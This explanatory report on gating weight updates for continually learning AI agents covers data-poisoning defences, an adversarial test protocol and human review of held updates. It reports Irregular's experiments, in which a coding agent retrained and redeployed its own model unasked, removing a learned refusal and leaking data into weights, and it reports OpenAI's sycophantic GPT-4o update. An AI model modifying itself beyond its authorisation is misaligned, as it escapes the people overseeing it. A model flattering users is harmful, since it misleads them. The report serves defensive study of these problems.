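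For each defence, Wang and colleagues worked out when a simple attack quickly moves the classifier to a chosen target and when no attack can reach that target, however many examples it uses. The length limit always allowed the quick attack. The slab defence was the strongest of the three filters they tested in experiments, and it could resist the attacks when its threshold was set to keep 70% to 80% of clean examples. These results concern particular targets, mainly a classifier with its decisions reversed, so they don't show that an attacker with another goal, such as a backdoor, would fail.

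How easily a learner recovers also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who adds 10% as many poisoned points as there are clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples in a one-dimensional task. In a task with 10,000 dimensions, the same proportion of poison can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each clean example in that task corrects the learner on only one dimension, so the effect of the poison spreads faster than the corrections. A language model has far more dimensions, but its examples also have much more in common.

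The best thresholds usually kept 70% or 90% of the data. Looser ones let in too much poison, and stricter ones removed so many clean examples that the learner could no longer recover from the poison that passed. False rejections can therefore reduce security as well as usefulness.

### A test protocol

Engineers should run the following test in a separate copy of the system, with no real users.

1. **State the attacker's position.** Write down the goal, the knowledge and the control, following NIST's categories. Include the share of examples, their timing, any influence over feedback or sources, and the number of attempts. Test at least one attacker who knows the method, the threshold, the reference set and the weights.
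2. **Freeze the gate.** Fix every threshold and choose the reference set before the final test begins.
3. **Hold out the attackers.** One team can use known attacks to build the gate. A second team, which took no part in building it, then receives the full specification and designs new ones. *Obfuscated Gradients* compares a final adaptive attack to a model's final exam on unseen data. If the engineers change the gate afterwards, they need new attacks.
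4. **Check the attacks.** Run each attack without the gate to confirm that it works, and compare it with a version that ignores the gate. If the informed version does no better, give the second team more time before trusting the result.
5. **Measure the harm.** Report how the agent behaves after training, as well as how many examples the gate caught. For each goal, use the attack that did best, and record how many submissions it needed and how many alarms it raised.
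6. **Report false rejections beside detections.** Use the same thresholds on a clean stream that includes corrections to old facts, unfamiliar topics and new skills, and give a separate rate for each. Also give the share of alarms that would be false if poison were as rare as the operator expects.

The last step matters because a gate that rejects everything catches every poisoned example. A report of GradSentry's results on WebQA, for instance, should state that it caught 100% of the poisoned examples and rejected about 8% of clean examples during the attack and 10.6% when there was no attack. A single F1 score doesn't show these rates separately.

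The test also needs many different attacks. If a gate stops all 20 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss, and small variations on one idea would add little evidence.

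## Using the gate as a point of human oversight

Even a gate that withstands a determined attacker will hold some updates because its tests are inconclusive, and a person must then decide whether to accept them. The gate lets that person stop a change before it reaches users, see a record of what changed, and go back to an approved version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists similar features for AI agents in general: channels for people to approve actions or take over, hooks for rollback, and tamper-evident logs.

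Most updates never reach a person. If the gate holds about one in twenty for review, people oversee the other nineteen only by choosing the tests, the reference set and the thresholds. Those choices deserve at least as much scrutiny as any single held update.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose the gate holds an update to the folder agent and displays the message "0.12 nats, limit 0.1". The reviewer can't tell from this message or from a Fisher score whether the change is an improvement, or even that it concerns file deletion.

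The most useful addition is a list of the prompts whose answers changed most. The gate already computes a KL divergence for each prompt, so sorting the prompts by it takes almost no extra work. A random sample of 10 prompts from a reference set of 500 has only a 2% chance of including any particular prompt.

For each of those prompts, the reviewer needs to see the probabilities or many sampled answers. With only one answer from each version, there is a 63% chance that both ask for confirmation, even though the update tripled the probability of immediate deletion. Twenty answers from each version would include about two immediate deletions before the update and six after.

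The reviewer also needs the training examples that conflict most with the trusted loss, the accounts that supplied them and the reward each example received. Thirty near-identical examples from one account suggest poisoning. If the examples come from many ordinary users but the reward counted every fast deletion as a success, the reward is probably the problem. If the accounts and rewards both look fine, the new habit may be a side effect, in which case deleting data won't fix it.

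When an update changes a fact, the reviewer needs a source for the new fact from outside the system, since the model's own scores don't show whether the change is a correction or a lie. The reviewer should also know what rejecting the update would discard, such as everything it taught the agent about a new software library.

### How many updates a reviewer can handle

The table uses the error rates from the earlier example: one update in 1,000 is harmful, the gate catches 90% of those, and it holds 5% of the clean ones. Each model gets an update every five hours, and each review takes two hours, which is a guess.

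| What the operator runs | Updates per day | Held per day | Review hours per day | Harmful updates among those held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.5 | One every 231 days |
| A separate adapter for each of 100 customers | 480 | 24 | 49 | One every 2.3 days |
| A separate adapter for each of 1,000 customers | 4,800 | 244 | 488 | 4.3 a day |

One person can easily handle the first case alongside other work. The third case requires about 61 full-time reviewers, each of whom would see a harmful update roughly once every 14 working days.

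People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing an update is a different task, so these rates may not carry over. If reviewers did miss 30% of the harmful updates they saw, the gate and reviewers together would stop 63% of harmful updates instead of 90%. An operator can measure the real miss rate by slipping known harmful updates into the queue, in a form that can't go live by accident.

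The gate also holds updates at night and at weekends. An update held at 6 pm on a Friday waits 63 hours, or more than 12 cycles, for a reviewer who starts at 9 am on Monday. If training continues from the held weights, every later update contains a change that nobody has approved. The loop should instead continue from the last approved version without the held batch, or stop.

Someone also has to be responsible for the queue of held updates, with the authority to reject an update even if it would raise revenue. If nobody responds, the update should expire, because a gate that releases held updates after a deadline only delays them.

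### Closing the other routes to the weights

Human reviewers at the gate will miss any update that bypasses it. In Irregular's experiments, a coding agent replaced its own model without being told to, using tools that a maintenance worker might plausibly have.

The same open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) powered both the coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", an invented query language. The application at first translated none of the test queries correctly. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the model's weights and a way to deploy a new version.

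Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code suggested training, though they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. These experiments are good evidence that an ordinary instruction can lead to self-modification, but weaker evidence about how common it is in everyday maintenance, because retraining is a sensible repair for a model that doesn't know the language at all.

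The repair could also cause other changes. Irregular showed that retraining could leave sensitive information in the model's weights, so that the model could repeat it even after losing access to the files it came from, and that self-modification could remove a learned refusal. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, and a test of kelp queries would have detected neither.

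Irregular recommends separate controls on whether a task permits changes to the model at all and on how people evaluate and approve the resulting model. Permission to train and permission to deploy may each be reasonable on its own, but an agent with both can make a lasting change that nobody authorised.

The gate counts as oversight only if every change to the live weights passes through it, including emergency repairs, merged adapters and compressed copies. An operator can enforce this with digital signatures. The gate signs the exact file it tested, and the machines that serve users load only files with a valid signature.

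The agent must not have direct or indirect access to the signing key, the gate's code, the thresholds or the reference set. The operator gives it indirect access by refreshing the reference set from the agent's sessions, because the agent's new habits then gradually become the standard for judging its next update. People can change the reference set when the right behaviour changes, but they should record who changed it and rerun the gate's calibration afterwards.

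### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update did not come from a self-updating loop, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a harmful update passed a set of checks.

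The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A gate that tested the changes one at a time could have accepted them all, so the gate needs to test the combined model that users will receive.

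Before the release, OpenAI had these signals:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process, though staff had discussed the risk and had research under way on related problems |

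The testers had noticed something that made them uneasy, but they couldn't measure it. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

A numerical gate might not have done better. A KL test would probably have detected a change, but OpenAI meant to change the model's behaviour, so a large divergence alone would have been little reason to reject the update. A gradient test that used thumbs-up ratings as its trusted measure would have favoured the update. A test that compared the model's probability of agreeing with a mistaken user with its probability of correcting them might have caught the sycophancy, but someone would first have had to decide to test for it.

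OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A loop that updated the model every five hours would have produced about 14 more updates between Thursday and Sunday, each trained partly on users' reactions to the sycophantic model. The prompt change altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so a gate on weight updates would not have tested it.

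OpenAI has since committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under the same policy, a reviewer at the gate must be able to reject an update even when all its scores are within their limits.

### Staged release and rollback

OpenAI's A/B test was a small *staged release*, in which some users get the new version first. A staged release can reveal harms that no reference set covers, because real users ask about things that engineers didn't think of. But someone still has to measure the right thing, and the test group may suffer the harm.

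Staging also needs time to reveal rare harms. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a day and 1% of them go to the new version for one five-hour cycle. The new version then handles about 2,080 requests, and a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests has an 81% chance of not appearing. Staging therefore suits a slower schedule better, such as a daily release that combines several updates.

Rollback limits how long a harmful version stays live. It is the only one of these checkpoints that still works after a harmful update has passed every test. It is also the main reason to keep old versions. But it can't recover a customer's deleted folder or take back advice that someone has followed.

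### Updates small enough to inspect

Another option is to confine each update to a small, named part of the network. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 27-billion-parameter agent that carries out household tasks in a text simulation. Between stretches of work, the agent read its own record and found that it had wasted about a third of its steps because its replies hit the length limit before reaching an action. It then looked for a direction in its internal states that separated concise replies from cut-off ones, and edited one block of weights along that direction.

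The edit was a *rank-one* update, the product of two lists of numbers. In a 4,096 by 4,096 block, such an edit can change all 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers describe it completely. An operator can store it separately, test it at different strengths, and subtract it to undo it.

The agent compared the edit with its unchanged self in 13 tests, and the edit then had to pass a final test on 256 tasks that the agent could not use. On new tasks, the edited agent completed 45.2%, up from 41.6%, and wasted 39.5% of its steps, down from 45.9%. Across four sessions, this was the only edit the agent kept. In another session, an edit seemed to help in the agent's own small tests, but the reserved tasks didn't confirm the improvement, so the agent withdrew the edit. A 9-billion-parameter version edited itself without running any tests, and its edit failed the final one.

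This is decent evidence for reserving test questions that the agent can't see, but the procedure isn't human oversight, because no person took part. The agent chose the problem, wrote the edit and ran most of the tests. A reviewer can see from the edit that it affects one early attention layer and that the agent meant it to shorten replies, but neither the edit nor the household results can show whether the same direction also affects refusals.

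The size of a weight update is a poor guide to its effect. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Changing about 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total, raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An equally small edit could presumably do comparable damage. Confining updates to a small part of the model makes them easier to trace and remove, but each one still needs the same behavioural tests as a change to the whole model.

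The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative goes further and suggests separating "stable" components, which hold safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones that learn. A gate could then reject any update to the stable part without computing a score. But the plastic part would still affect the answers. There is also evidence that helpful and harmful updates use largely the same directions, which suggests that current networks don't divide neatly into these two parts.

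### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act has a rule for *high-risk* systems that keep learning after sale. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* to the system requires a new assessment.

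myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces the exception for learning systems. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered the change. The documentation must also describe the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and a gate could be one of them.

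In 2022, the US Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. The manufacturer should set the tests' acceptance criteria beforehand, which is also the first requirement of a calibrated gate.

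Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a test based on Fisher information, KL divergence, gradients or influence. The FDA focuses on how well the device performs its intended task. The AI Act requires high-risk systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. It also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. The Act leaves the choice of method to the provider. A general coding assistant isn't normally a high-risk system or a medical device, so a loop like Composer's would usually fall outside both sets of rules on planned changes.

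### Do the rules assume a fixed model?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current frameworks, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a model and deploying it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, makes a similar case. Some laws use the computing power spent on training to determine which models are regulated. Both this measure and audits before release become worse guides to a model's ability if it keeps learning in use. Rules on the developer's conduct may also become less effective if the important changes happen after the model has left the developer's control.

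European and American regulators have anticipated learning systems by making exceptions for planned changes, so the claim that the rules assume a fixed model is too broad. But the exceptions fit a narrow product much better than a general agent. The maker of software that reads medical scans can say in advance that retraining will use scans from new hospitals and that accuracy must not fall below a stated level, while the operator of a general agent can't list what a million users will teach it next month.

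A gate might help to close that gap by defining the permitted changes with limits instead of a list. For example, a provider could declare that every live version will stay within 0.1 nats of the anchor on a named reference set and pass a fixed suite of safety tests. It is unsettled whether a regulator would accept this as a change "determined in advance". A regulator would have good reason to hesitate, since a small distance on the reference set is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside it.

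Wilf-Townsend also acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive in a form that matters to regulators, or may amount to little more than a better memory. The worry about developers losing control is much weaker for a model like Composer, whose developer collects the data, trains the model and serves everybody the same version. It is strongest when each customer has a separate copy that learns. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. Although the agent caused the change, they are the least able of the three to detect it.

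A gate's records could show which update introduced the discrimination, what data it used and who approved it, but a court or legislature would still have to decide who pays. Keeping such records for every customer's copy reduces users' privacy, because a reviewer has to read what users wrote to find out what the model has learned.
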